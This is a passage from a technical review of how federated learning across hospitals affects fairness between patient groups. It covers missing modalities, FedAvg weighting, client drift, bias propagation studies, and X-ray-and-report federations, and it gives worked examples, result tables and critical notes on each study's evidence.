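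$$\Pr(Y \mid M, X_O) = \sum_z \Pr(Y \mid X_O, z)\,\Pr(z \mid M, X_O)$$

The adjusted version replaces the weights:

$$\Pr(Y \mid M, do(X_O)) = \sum_z \Pr(Y \mid X_O, z)\,\Pr(z \mid M)$$

The symbol $do(X_O)$ means that the data are treated as though an experimenter had set their values, so those values can no longer provide information about $z$. The mask still can, so the formula's prediction for an unscanned patient still partly reflects what kind of patient usually goes without a scan.

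Because $Z$ is unobserved, Zhu and colleagues build a substitute. They take patients with complete records, hide one modality at random, run these records through a trained network, and cluster the network's internal features. The cluster averages stand in for the values of $Z$. This is the weakest step for fairness, because random hiding captures what a record looks like without a given modality, but not why a real patient lacks it. Another part of the method tries to separate features that bear on the disease from those merely correlated with it. For example, brain shrinkage from normal aging can look like a sign of Alzheimer's disease.

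The full method improved every model it was added to. On MIMIC-IV, it raised the strongest model's AUROC for predicting death from 0.900 to 0.928. Without the missingness adjustment, the AUROC was 0.923, so most of the gain came from separating the features. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the adjustment added little because few modalities were missing.

They also tested missingness linked to patient groups, which random masking leaves out. They divided the MIMIC-IV patients into six groups by age and severity of illness, and hid data more often for younger and less ill patients. At the starting level, for example, they hid laboratory values for 30% of the young patients with mild illness and 8% of the old patients with severe illness. They then raised these rates until 30% of all modality data were missing. Two existing methods did worse in the groups that had lost the most data, and the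 versions with causal adjustment did better in all six groups.

This is good evidence that unequal availability matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Death may be harder to predict in younger patients even with full records, and only a comparison with the same six groups before masking would separate that from the effect of missing data. The paper also reports only AUROC for these groups, not sensitivity.

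In a separate test on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, age dropped out of the ten most influential inputs after the adjustment. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies less on spurious demographic correlations. But a model that ignores age can still miss more disease in older patients, and they did not compare its errors by age in that test. They also did not vary missingness by race or sex in any of their experiments, and all of the experiments used pooled records.

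## How averaging across different populations changes the gaps between patient groups

Federated averaging can change the gaps between patient groups even when every hospital has results from the same tests. Hospitals with different patients send back different models, and the average may be fairer or less fair than the model each hospital could have trained alone.

### What a small weight means for a hospital's patients

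Suppose three hospitals train a model together, and most patients at the smallest hospital belong to a group that is rare at the other two.

| Hospital | Records | FedAvg weight | Patients in the minority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,000 | 0.80 | 160 (2%) |
| Medium | 1,500 | 0.15 | 30 (2%) |
| Small | 500 | 0.05 | 300 (60%) |

The small hospital treats 61% of the minority patients but has only 5% of the weight. Across the federation, the minority group makes up 490 of 10,000 records. A change to the model that lowers the average loss by 0.01 for everyone else therefore improves FedAvg's objective unless it raises the minority group's average loss by more than 0.19.

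Weighting the three hospitals equally would raise the minority group's share of the objective from 4.9% to 21%. But this is a crude way to protect a patient group, because each patient at the small hospital would count 16 times as much as one at the large hospital, and the 160 minority patients at the large hospital would each count less than half as much as before.

Changing the weights the server uses to average models may not protect the worst-served hospital. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) tested this on text classification, a non-medical task, with ten very different clients. The worst-served client's accuracy fell from 20.5% under FedAvg to 19.6% and 17.4% under two settings of the new weights.

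Small hospitals can still gain from joining a federation when their data carry little weight in the average. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared federated and local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals. For a small neural network, federation raised the AUROC by 0.06 on average, and the large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern for predicting iron deficiency at 25 blood donation centres. A federated method that adapts the model to each centre improved results at 24 of them, with the largest gains at centres whose own models were weakest. Both results concern gaps between sites, so they don't show whether any patient group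 within a site fell behind.

### Client drift

FedAvg minimises the same average loss as centralized training on pooled records, but it can produce a different model because of local training, not because of how it weights the hospitals. Local training pulls each hospital's model towards whatever best suits its own patients (client drift), and the average of those models may not be the best one for all the patients together.

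A model with a single parameter is enough to show it. Let $w$ be how strongly the model treats a faint shadow on an X-ray as a sign of disease, and let hospital $k$ have the loss

$$F_k(w) = \frac{a_k}{2}(w - m_k)^2$$

where $m_k$ is the best value for its patients and $a_k$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from that value. In $E$ local steps of size $\eta$, the hospital covers a fraction $q_k$ of the distance to $m_k$. If $p_k$ is its weight in the average, repeated rounds settle at $w^*$:

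$$q_k = 1 - (1 - \eta a_k)^E, \qquad w^* = \frac{\sum_k p_k q_k m_k}{\sum_k p_k q_k}$$

Suppose the best value of $w$ is 0 at the two larger hospitals and 1 at the small one, and $a_k$ is 1 at the larger hospitals and 10 at the small one, where misreading the shadow is a much more serious error. With $\eta = 0.05$ and one local step per round, $w$ settles at 0.345, the same value that centralized training gives. With 20 local steps it settles at 0.076, and with unlimited steps at 0.05, the small hospital's share of the records. Training on pooled data moves $w$ further towards the small hospital's best value because its patients' losses are steeper, and long local training removes most of this effect.

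Drift can also help them. If $a_k$ were only 0.1 at the small hospital, centralized training would give 0.005 and unlimited local steps would give 0.05. A hospital therefore can't predict which way a gap will move just from knowing that drift is present.

Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, measured how much drift harms models that predict death in hospital. They built one federation from 12 care units of a Boston hospital, where the emergency department had 78.7% of the stays, and another from 49 US hospitals, none with more than 5.5% of the stays. Across the care units, FedAvg performed best after about seven rounds and then got worse. By round 50, its AUROC was 0.084 below its peak. Across the 49 hospitals, FedAvg kept improving until near the end of training.

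They also tried SCAFFOLD, which corrects for drift by adding an estimate of the average direction across all clients at every local step and subtracting an estimate of the client's own direction. With the same type of local optimizer, tuned in each case, this correction raised the AUROC by 0.008 among the care units and 0.004 among the hospitals.

The correction did little for the age gap. Among the care units, the AUROC was 0.073 lower for patients aged 65 or over than for younger ones under FedAvg, and 0.071 lower under SCAFFOLD. The results by race are less uniform:

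| Care-unit federation | FedAvg AUROC | SCAFFOLD AUROC | Deaths in the average test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.860 | 0.871 | 1,413 |
| Black | 0.867 | 0.882 | 222 |
| Asian | 0.831 | 0.847 | 85 |
| Hispanic | 0.853 | 0.906 | 66 |

Hispanic patients gained about five times as much as White patients, as one would expect if drift had harmed a small group more than a large one. But with 66 deaths per test set, the difference could be partly chance, and Hispanic patients gained only 0.011 in the 49-hospital federation. Tertulino and colleagues compared groups only between federated methods, so their results can't show whether federation itself widened a gap relative to centralized training. All clients used the same types of data (demographics, admission details and a panel of blood tests).

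### Bias propagation between US states

In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) first described how one client's bias can spread to the others. Their main data came from the US census, with each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico as a client. Every client had 1,000 training records, so FedAvg weighted them equally, and differences in dataset size can't explain the results.

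They trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance, or had a job, using inputs that included sex and race. For each task, they compared standalone models, which each client trained on its own records, with a centralized model and a federated one. They measured the equalized odds gap on 2,000 test records from each client and averaged the results across clients. For race, the gap is the largest difference between any two of nine groups. Some of those groups must be tiny in a sample of 2,000, so the measured race gaps are probably too large.

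They ran the same comparison on photographs of celebrities, with the task of predicting age.

| Task | Groups | Standalone | Centralized | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income | race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance | sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance | race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment | sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
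| Employment | race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs | sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

In income prediction, federation widened the sex gap by more than a third, from 0.146 to 0.198. Accuracy also rose, from 73.8% to 78.5%, so a state that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that joining helped.

Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm adds bias of its own, because a centralized model trained on the same records had a smaller gap. For the gap between sexes in income prediction, the evidence for this is weaker than the overall increase suggests. Centralized training also widened the gap, to 0.177, which accounts for about three-fifths of the increase from standalone to federated training. The remaining 0.021 is smaller than the standard deviation of the centralized result over five runs (0.030). The demographic parity gap varied less between runs and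 also rose, from 0.167 with standalone training to 0.203 with centralized and 0.217 with federated training.

#### How one state's bias reached the others

The average hides large differences between states. Federation tended to produce a fairer model for states whose standalone models had the widest gaps, and a less fair one for states with the narrowest gaps. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since all the states receive the same model and a state that starts with an unusually wide gap has more room to improve.

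A more direct test followed each client's effect on the others. Let $\theta_t$ be the global model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ the average without client $i$'s update, and $\Delta(\theta, D_j)$ the gap of model $\theta$ on client $j$'s data. The influence of client $i$ on client $j$ is

$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\right]$$

Client $i$'s influence on client $j$ is positive if $i$ makes the model fairer for $j$. Clients whose models had wide gaps when trained alone tended to have a negative influence on the others, and the harm from the five most biased clients accumulated throughout training. Within a round, local training narrowed the model's gap at the least biased state and widened it at the most biased state, while averaging had the opposite effect at each.

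Chang and Shokri then looked for the bias inside the model by estimating how much each input contributed to each prediction. Sex contributed more to the federated model's predictions than to the centralized model's. Training in biased states enlarged the parameters that act directly on the sex input, 104 out of 1,792, and averaging carried this increase into the federated model. Shrinking those parameters to a tenth of their size cut the equalized odds gap from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96. Scaling the other first-layer parameters barely changed the gap.

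This is strong evidence about where the bias was in that model, but the remedy depends on sex being an explicit input, which a chest X-ray classifier usually doesn't have. Any information about sex would be spread through the image features, so nobody could look up which parameters to shrink. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work.

### Skin lesions at four medical centres

Chang and Shokri also ran a medical experiment on skin-lesion images from the ISIC2019 collection. They used the four centres with more than 1,900 images, took 1,500 training images from each, and trained a model to choose among nine diagnoses. The gap is the difference in accuracy between male and female patients. All figures are percentages or percentage points, with standard deviations over four runs.

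| Centre | Accuracy, standalone | Accuracy, FedAvg | Sex gap, standalone | Sex gap, FedAvg | Sex gap, centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 ± 0.8 | 54.6 ± 11.7 | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 5.6 ± 4.4 | 3.3 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 97.2 ± 0.9 | 90.8 ± 11.8 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 4.7 ± 5.8 | 1.1 ± 1.1 |
| 3 | 77.0 ± 2.4 | 70.2 ± 10.8 | 6.0 ± 4.0 | 13.0 ± 2.5 | 6.0 ± 3.2 |
| 4 | 71.7 ± 5.7 | 53.6 ± 10.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 6.6 ± 2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.9 |

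The average gap widened at every centre under FedAvg, but at Centres 1 and 2 the increase was smaller than the standard deviation of the federated result. At Centre 4, centralized training widened the gap nearly as much, so most of the increase may come from combining the data. The effect of FedAvg is clearest at Centre 3, where the gap doubled under FedAvg and stayed the same under centralized training.

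The accuracy figures are a bigger problem for the comparison. Federation lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points at all four centres, and accuracy varied by more than 10 points between runs. Chang and Shokri suspect client drift, which is plausible for these data. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) reports that the centres in a six-centre dataset from the same source differ in size, in their mix of diagnoses, and in the features a pre-trained network extracts from their images. Using equal samples from each centre removed only the difference in size. The test shows that a federated model that trains poorly can have wide sex gaps, but it is weak evidence about one that trains well.

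### Where federated training narrowed the gaps

Federation narrowed every gap in the census table for health insurance and employment, and it also raised accuracy. The race gap for employment fell from 0.374 to 0.237, and the sex gap for health insurance, already small, fell from 0.042 to 0.029. Centralized training produced almost the same results, so the improvements probably came from learning from more people.

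*FairMed-FL* (2025) found that federated training on chest X-rays reduced the gaps between demographic groups, improved results for the worst-served groups, and raised overall performance. The study used two public datasets, split among clients by sex and age, with some federations drawing on one dataset and others on both.

Each comparison model in *FairMed-FL* was trained on one client's data. The study calls these models centralized, but in Chang and Shokri's terms they are standalone. A model trained mostly on men's data will probably perform poorly on women, and joining a federation with clients that have mostly women should help. The result is encouraging for a hospital with a narrow patient population. It doesn't conflict with the finding that federated training can be less fair than pooling the same records, because *FairMed-FL* did not make that comparison.

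*Federated learning for fair autism spectrum disorder screening across age-heterogeneous populations* reports that a centralized model trained on adults lost 14.2% of its accuracy when tested on children, against 7.6% for the federated model. From children to adults, the losses were 9.8% and 4.3%. The study attributes the federated model's smaller losses to its exposure to more varied data. If so, pooled training on the same data might have reduced the losses just as much.

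### Later tests on hospital records

When Li and colleagues introduced the FairFedMed benchmark in 2025, they noted that most research on group fairness in federated learning used non-medical tasks. More medical evidence now exists, but none of it repeats Chang and Shokri's full analysis of how bias passes between clients.

A different team, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FairFML*, used 7,425 cases of cardiac arrest from a North American registry to predict which patients would leave hospital with good brain function. They divided the cases by race or by age into four or six simulated sites, and measured the gap between men and women. Plain FedAvg was occasionally fairer than the centralized and local models, on some measures and at some sites. This is neither the consistent harm of the income task nor the consistent benefit of the employment task. (Their main proposal was to add a fairness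 penalty to training.)

*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) used data from two hospitals in Florida. Gainesville supplied 51,953 operations for training and Jacksonville 18,502, so their weights in the average were about 0.74 and 0.26. African American patients made up 14% of the training patients at Gainesville and 35% at Jacksonville. For most complications, the federated and centralized models had about the same AUROC. The exception was a long stay in intensive care. When the models used only information from before surgery, federation raised the AUROC for that outcome from 0.89 to 0.90 at Gainesville and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.87 at Jacksonville.

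That small client gap affects the two races unequally, because Jacksonville treated about 49% of the African American patients in the training data and 22% of the White patients. Ren and colleagues still found that the federated and centralized models had similar patterns across race, sex and age groups.

Federated training does not always change the gaps between patient groups. In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, federated logistic regression reproduced the centralized model almost exactly. The confidence intervals of the coefficients overlapped by more than 99%, and performance in patient subgroups also agreed closely. When a federated method produces the same model as centralized training, the gaps are the same too.

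Outside medicine, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that bias spreads when clients fine-tune a language model together, even when only 33% of the data is biased. However, they measured stereotypes in the model's language, which is very different from measuring differences in diagnostic sensitivity.

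### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare federated models with different baselines. A hospital deciding whether to join needs a comparison with its own model, while a researcher asking whether the algorithm causes bias needs a comparison with a model trained centrally on the pooled data. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses the pre-trained model from which the clients start, and counts bias as amplified if the combined model has a wider gap. It also warns that opposite biases may not cancel out, because the clients' conflicting updates can interfere with each other.

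Differences between client populations may also widen the gaps between groups. In Chang and Shokri's data, the mix of groups differed between states for the income task but was much more similar for the other two tasks, which is consistent with the wider gaps for income. But the gaps can widen without such differences. When clients received random shares of a single dataset of celebrity photographs, the sex gap still rose from 0.222 under centralized training to 0.264 under FedAvg.

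If drift caused the wider income gaps, methods that counter drift should narrow them. Chang and Shokri tried five alternatives to FedAvg, and four gave sex gaps between 0.199 and 0.203, no better than FedAvg's 0.198. SCAFFOLD reduced the gap to 0.099, but its accuracy was only 69.5%, below that of the standalone models. Chang and Shokri used the same local learning rate for every method, whereas Tertulino and colleagues found that SCAFFOLD's best learning rate differed a hundredfold between their two federations, so SCAFFOLD may have been badly tuned in the census test. Whether a well-tuned drift correction would narrow the gap remains untested.

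Whether a gap between groups is visible also depends on the measure. The medical studies by Tertulino and Ren compared groups mainly by AUROC, which can hide a difference in sensitivity. On the income task, Chang and Shokri found little difference between men's and women's ROC curves, even though the equalized odds gap was nearly 20 points. The precision-recall curve, which shows what share of the people the model flags are true cases, did show a difference.

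### Reweighting the records

Chang and Shokri also tested a simple remedy on the income task, a reweighting method that Abay and colleagues adapted for federated learning in 2020. It gives each combination of group $a$ and label $y$ a weight in the training loss:

$$W(a,y) = \frac{\Pr(A=a)\,\Pr(Y=y)}{\Pr(A=a, Y=y)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated. Suppose half the people are women and 30% of all people earn more than $50,000. High-earning women would then make up 15% of the records if income didn't depend on sex. If they make up only 10%, each of their records gets a weight of 1.5.

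| Training on the income task | Accuracy | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.5% | 0.198 | 0.514 |
| Reweighted by sex, local counts | 78.1% | 0.045 | 0.521 |
| Reweighted by sex, global counts | 78.1% | 0.044 | 0.516 |
| Reweighted by race, local counts | 78.3% | 0.196 | 0.367 |
| Reweighted by race, global counts | 78.3% | 0.204 | 0.353 |

Reweighting by sex cut the sex gap by more than three-quarters, to well below the standalone figure of 0.146, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, but the race gap stayed near 0.52. Each state could compute the weights from its own records with nearly the same result, which is useful where hospitals do not want to share even group counts. Reweighting by race had the opposite effect, though it still left a race gap of at least 0.35. Chang and Shokri add that part of the improvement in women's results came from worsening men's, and that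 clients may disagree about which gap to close.

A hospital federation would therefore have to decide in advance which groups to protect, and patients belong to several at once. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies. Twenty-two addressed gaps between patient groups, but only four considered combinations such as race and sex. The weights also remove any association between group and label from the training data. In diagnosis, that would hide a real difference between two groups in how common a disease is, so the model could misjudge the risk in both.

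Neither reweighting nor a larger federation can correct records that are wrong or missing at every hospital. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) gives the example of pain relief, which tends to be weaker for Black patients than for White patients who report similar pain. If ten hospitals share this pattern, it will be in all ten sets of treatment records that the model learns from.

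## What happens when hospitals with different modalities train one model

Hospitals that hold different types of data can have trouble training one model together, even if they treat similar patients. Some parts of the model learn from only a few hospitals, while the parts they all use receive updates suited to different inputs.

### How averaging dilutes an encoder's updates

Suppose that four hospitals with equal numbers of records all have X-rays, but only Hospital 1 has radiology reports. During a round, Hospital 1 changes the text encoder's parameters from $w_t$ to $w_t + \Delta$. The other three have no text and return the encoder unchanged. FedAvg then gives

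$$w_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{4}(w_t + \Delta) + \tfrac{3}{4}w_t = w_t + \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta$$

The text encoder moves only a quarter of the step that Hospital 1 took. In the simplest case, this only delays training. If Hospital 1's local training would close half the remaining distance to the encoder's best setting each round, averaging closes only an eighth. After 10 rounds, 26% of the distance remains instead of 0.1%, but after 50 rounds almost none remains either way. The delay may do more harm in real training, because the rest of the model could learn to classify without text before the text encoder becomes useful.

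Dilution grows with the number of records the non-contributing hospitals have. Debnath, Saha and Misra (2026), in *OmniMed-FL*, let simulated hospitals with fewer than four records skip training but kept their unchanged models in the average, where they had almost no weight because they had so few records. A large hospital without reports would slow the text encoder's training much more.

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *RELIEF*, a study of wearable sensors, worked out the error that dilution causes. If $c$ of $N$ equally weighted clients have a modality and the rest send back no change, the squared bias of the averaged update is

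$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)^2 \lVert \bar{g} \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average update that the clients with the modality would make. With one client in four, that is 9/16 of the squared size of the update itself.

### Conflicting updates in the fusion layer

Every hospital trains the fusion layer, but the hospitals without reports train it on padding where the text should be. Take a fusion layer that only adds two signals, $x$ from the X-ray and $r$ from the report:

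$$\text{score} = a\,x + b\,r$$

In this example, reports are the better guide, so Hospital 1's best weights are $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$. At the other three hospitals $r$ is always zero, so their best $a$ is 1 and training there doesn't change $b$. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best weights, the average settles at $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.8$.

For a sick patient with $x = r = 1$, every hospital's own model gives a score of 1. The averaged model gives 1.6 if the patient has a report and 0.8 if not. With a shared threshold of 0.9, it would miss the disease at the three hospitals without reports. It would also give false alarms for patients who have reports and signals well below 1. Training on pooled records would avoid much of this, because it would choose $a$ and $b$ together. A real fusion layer has far more parameters and can partly adapt to padding, but it has the same kind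 of conflict.

Wu and colleagues measured such a conflict in a model that recognises physical activities from four sensors. Of their eight clients, three had all four sensors, three had an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and two had only an accelerometer. They compared the clients' updates to the fusion parameters that handle accelerometer data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.78 between clients with all four sensors, but 0.41 between those clients and the ones with only an accelerometer. A missing modality can therefore disturb how the model uses a modality that every client has.

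### Averaging only over the hospitals that have the modality

If the server averages each modality's parameters only over the hospitals that have it, the text encoder moves the full step $\Delta$. This removes the bias, but the noise from small batches and disagreement between clients no longer shrinks with the update. By the formulas in *RELIEF*, the variance is $N^2/c^2$ times its FedAvg value, or 16 times when one client in four has text.

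In the activity experiment, the full method raised the F1 score for the two rarest sensors from 37.5% to 52.8%. F1 is high only when a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. Overall F1 fell from 92.0% to 90.1% in this experiment but rose from 91.6% to 93.7% on a second dataset. The method also changes which parameters each device trains, so these figures do not isolate the effect of averaging.

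Restoring the step does not broaden the encoder's training data. The share of group $g$ among the records that train the encoder for modality $m$ is

$$s_{g,m} = \frac{\sum_{k \in C_m} n_{k,m}\, s_{k,g}}{\sum_{k \in C_m} n_{k,m}}$$

where $C_m$ is the set of hospitals with the modality, $n_{k,m}$ is the number of records at hospital $k$ that contain it, and $s_{k,g}$ is the group's share of those records. Let each of the four hospitals have 5,000 patients, with a minority group making up 10% at Hospital 1 and 40% at the others. The X-ray encoder learns from 6,500 minority patients and the text encoder from only 500, although the hospitals together treat 13 times as many.

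The text encoder could therefore be less accurate for that group at Hospital 1, and at any hospital that starts using reports later. This is inferred from the arithmetic, not measured. The problem should matter more for ECGs or scans, which can look different in older patients or in women, than for reports written in a standard style. Averaging in the other hospitals' unchanged copies of the encoder would not help, since they contain nothing about those hospitals' patients. Some methods combine or route encoders in more elaborate ways, but they can still learn a modality only from patients who have that type of data.

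### A test with X-rays and radiology reports

Saha, Mishra and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct medical test of modality incongruity in *Incongruent Multimodal Federated Learning for Medical Vision and Language-based Multi-label Disease Detection*, which extends their 2024 preprint. They tested whether hospitals with and without reports do better by training together on all their data or by training only on X-rays.

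The researchers used 91,685 pairs of frontal X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR and 3,547 from Open-I, a smaller public collection. They divided each collection among four simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and fluid around the lungs. All four hospitals had X-rays, while the number that also had reports varied between setups: four, three, one or none. They ran each setup with diseases spread evenly across the hospitals, moderately skewed and strongly skewed.

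These are the AUROCs under FedAvg, multiplied by 100:

| Hospitals with reports | MIMIC-CXR, even | MIMIC-CXR, moderate skew | MIMIC-CXR, strong skew | Open-I, even | Open-I, moderate skew | Open-I, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 98.00 | 96.89 | 96.10 | 93.01 | 88.79 | 84.37 |
| Three | 96.43 | 87.92 | 76.84 | 77.64 | 74.27 | 58.56 |
| One | 94.51 | 80.01 | 70.14 | 67.61 | 67.33 | 53.69 |
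| None | 94.05 | 92.26 | 91.12 | 66.85 | 76.12 | 75.18 |

The mixed federations outperformed X-ray-only training in every comparison when diseases were spread evenly across hospitals, though sometimes by less than a point, and did worse in every comparison under either level of skew. The most surprising result came from the strongly skewed MIMIC-CXR federation in which three of the four hospitals had reports. Its AUROC was 76.84, while training without any of the reports gave 91.12.

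On MIMIC-CXR, missing reports and strong skew between hospitals each do little harm alone, but together they cause a large loss. Compared with an even federation where every hospital has reports, removing one hospital's reports lowers performance by 1.57 points, strong skew lowers it by 1.90, and both together lower it by 21.16. A hospital network that tested each problem separately would badly underestimate the combined loss.

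This loss must come from how the hospitals trained together, not from a lack of information, because X-rays alone were enough to reach 91.12. The X-ray and the report share one transformer, so most of its parameters receive updates from both real and padded text.

Saha and colleagues suggest that models trained at hospitals with reports learn to concentrate on the text, while models trained at hospitals without reports have to learn from the images, so the models diverge. Consistent with this, the distances between models were larger in the mixed federations than when all hospitals had the same modalities.

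Reliance on text cannot be the whole explanation, since models trained at hospitals with reports should rely on text just as much when diseases are spread evenly. When diseases are spread unevenly, most cases of a disease may also end up at a hospital without reports. The shared model then trains on few reports that describe that disease, and the other hospitals have few X-rays of it. The experiments did not test this possibility.

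### How far the result can be trusted

The task may exaggerate the effect. Saha and colleagues used labels that a program had extracted from the radiology reports, and also gave the model the "Findings" section of those reports as input. The text could therefore contain the answer almost word for word, which makes the model rely on it unusually heavily. The hospitals' models might diverge less if the inputs were X-rays and laboratory values and the diagnosis came from neither.

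The image-only results on Open-I are also odd because AUROC rose from 66.85 with evenly distributed data to about 75 or 76 under skew, which normally makes training harder. If it had stayed at 66.85, the federation with three report-holding hospitals would have beaten image-only training under moderate skew and lost only under strong skew. MIMIC-CXR is better evidence because it has about 26 times as many records and no such anomaly.

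With only four hospitals, the results depend heavily on which diseases the random draw assigns to the hospital without reports. They are also single figures with no spread over repeated runs, and Debnath and colleagues found that repeated runs can vary greatly under severe skew. Still, the mixed federations did worse in all eight comparisons under skew, and 14 points is a large margin.

Saha and colleagues used only one architecture, and reports were always the missing modality. Their study shows that a mixed federation can perform worse overall, but they did not measure gaps by race, sex or age, so the study cannot show which patients are harmed most.

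### Remedies for mixed federations

Saha and colleagues tried three types of remedy. The first changes the attention mask, which determines which parts of the input the transformer may combine:

- The isolated mask keeps image and text apart. The results in the table above all use it.
- The causal mask lets each word draw on the image and on earlier words, but the image cannot draw on the text.
- The partially bidirectional mask also lets the image draw on the text, while each word still sees only the words before it.
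- The bidirectional mask lets everything draw on everything.

The bidirectional mask had the highest AUROC throughout. Averaged over the skewed federations, its AUROC was 3.27 points higher than the isolated mask's on Open-I and 4.54 points higher on MIMIC-CXR. Part of the original loss therefore came from a weak way of combining the modalities, but with three report-holding hospitals and strong skew, AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was still 10 points below image-only training.

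Another remedy is to fill in the missing reports before federated training begins. A modality imputation network converts each X-ray into a sequence of discrete codes and learns to generate the report from those codes, one word at a time. It trains at one hospital that has reports, then generates substitutes for the hospitals without them.

The remaining methods pull the hospitals' models together. FedProx, an existing method, penalises a local model for moving away from the global one. Saha and colleagues adapted it into FedMultiProx, which penalises the distance between hospitals with different modalities. A hospital without reports adds this term to its loss:

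$$\lambda \left\lVert \theta_u - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{m=1}^{q}\theta_m \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_u$ is its own model, the $\theta_m$ are the previous round's models from the $q$ hospitals with reports, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hospitals with reports do the reverse. MultiMOON applies the same idea to the models' internal features instead of their parameters.

MAD+ uses distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. Each hospital's model learns from a frozen model trained only on that hospital's data and from the average model of the hospitals with the other set of modalities.

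Two more methods need unlabelled patient data on the server. FedDF, another existing method, trains one model to match the average predictions of all the hospitals' models. The leave-one-out teacher (LOOT) adjusts each hospital's model in turn so that its features resemble those of the other three models.

These are the AUROCs under strong skew, where the server methods had both X-rays and reports to work with:

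| Method | MIMIC-CXR, three with reports | MIMIC-CXR, one with reports | Open-I, three with reports | Open-I, one with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, isolated mask | 76.84 | 70.14 | 58.56 | 53.69 |
| FedAvg, bidirectional mask | 81.13 | 76.09 | 61.84 | 57.55 |
| FedMultiProx | 78.20 | 72.34 | 62.27 | 58.12 |
| MultiMOON | 80.18 | 76.69 | 61.96 | 57.92 |
| MAD+ | 84.43 | 80.83 | 66.62 | 61.80 |
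| FedDF | 86.50 | 80.01 | 68.10 | 63.93 |
| LOOT | 89.60 | 84.29 | 70.94 | 65.25 |
| Imputation network | 93.36 | 92.08 | 79.61 | 76.78 |
| Image-only training | 91.12 | 91.12 | 75.18 | 75.18 |

Only the imputation network beat image-only training under strong skew. According to an appendix to the preprint, no method did so with three report-holding hospitals, but the preprint's results contradict this. The imputation network also beat image-only training in all four comparisons under moderate skew. LOOT did so in three of the four, but not on MIMIC-CXR when only one hospital had reports. When the server's data came from the other collection, LOOT's AUROC fell by 3.40 points on average.

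The imputation network worked even though its reports were not very accurate. Their BLEU-4 scores were between 0.04 and 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the overlap with the real reports in sequences of up to four words. Different wording accounts for only some of the low scores. For example, one patient's real report listed no consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but the generated report included an opacity "worrisome for pneumonia".

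A report generated from an X-ray adds no information about the patient beyond what the X-ray contains. The improvement over FedAvg therefore probably comes from giving all four hospitals the same kind of input and from what the network learned from the real reports at its own hospital. Under strong skew, the gain over ignoring the reports was 1 to 4.4 points.

Saha and colleagues expect the network to do worse if the hospitals have different kinds of images, but they did not test this. The network also learns from a single hospital's patients, so it raises the same concern about patient groups as a text encoder trained at one hospital.

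### When one modality dominates training

A model's preference for text is an example of modality dominance, in which the modality that is easier to learn takes over training and the others remain undertrained. This can happen inside a single hospital that has every modality. Suppose a model adds a score $s_X$ from the X-ray to a score $s_R$ from the report, and converts the sum into a probability of disease $\hat{p}$. With the usual loss, the signal that reaches the X-ray encoder's parameters $\theta_X$ is

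$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_X} = (\hat{p} - y)\,\frac{\partial s_X}{\partial \theta_X}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a sick patient. At the start $\hat{p}$ is about 0.5, so the error is 0.5. Once the report alone brings $\hat{p}$ to 0.95, the error is 0.05, and the X-ray encoder gets a tenth of the signal however badly it reads the image.

*Overcome Modal Bias in Multi-modal Federated Learning via Balanced Modality Selection* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied this outside medicine. In one experiment, 20 clients trained a model to recognise six emotions from recordings of actors. Every client had both sound and video, but Fan and colleagues made clients discard one modality at random during training, with different probabilities. They then measured the model's accuracy with each modality alone and with both.

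| Chance that a client discards a modality | Sound only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.2% | 20.6% | 50.7% |
| 20% | 50.6% | 28.6% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 34.6% | 55.7% |
| 80% | 48.1% | 50.9% | 61.2% |

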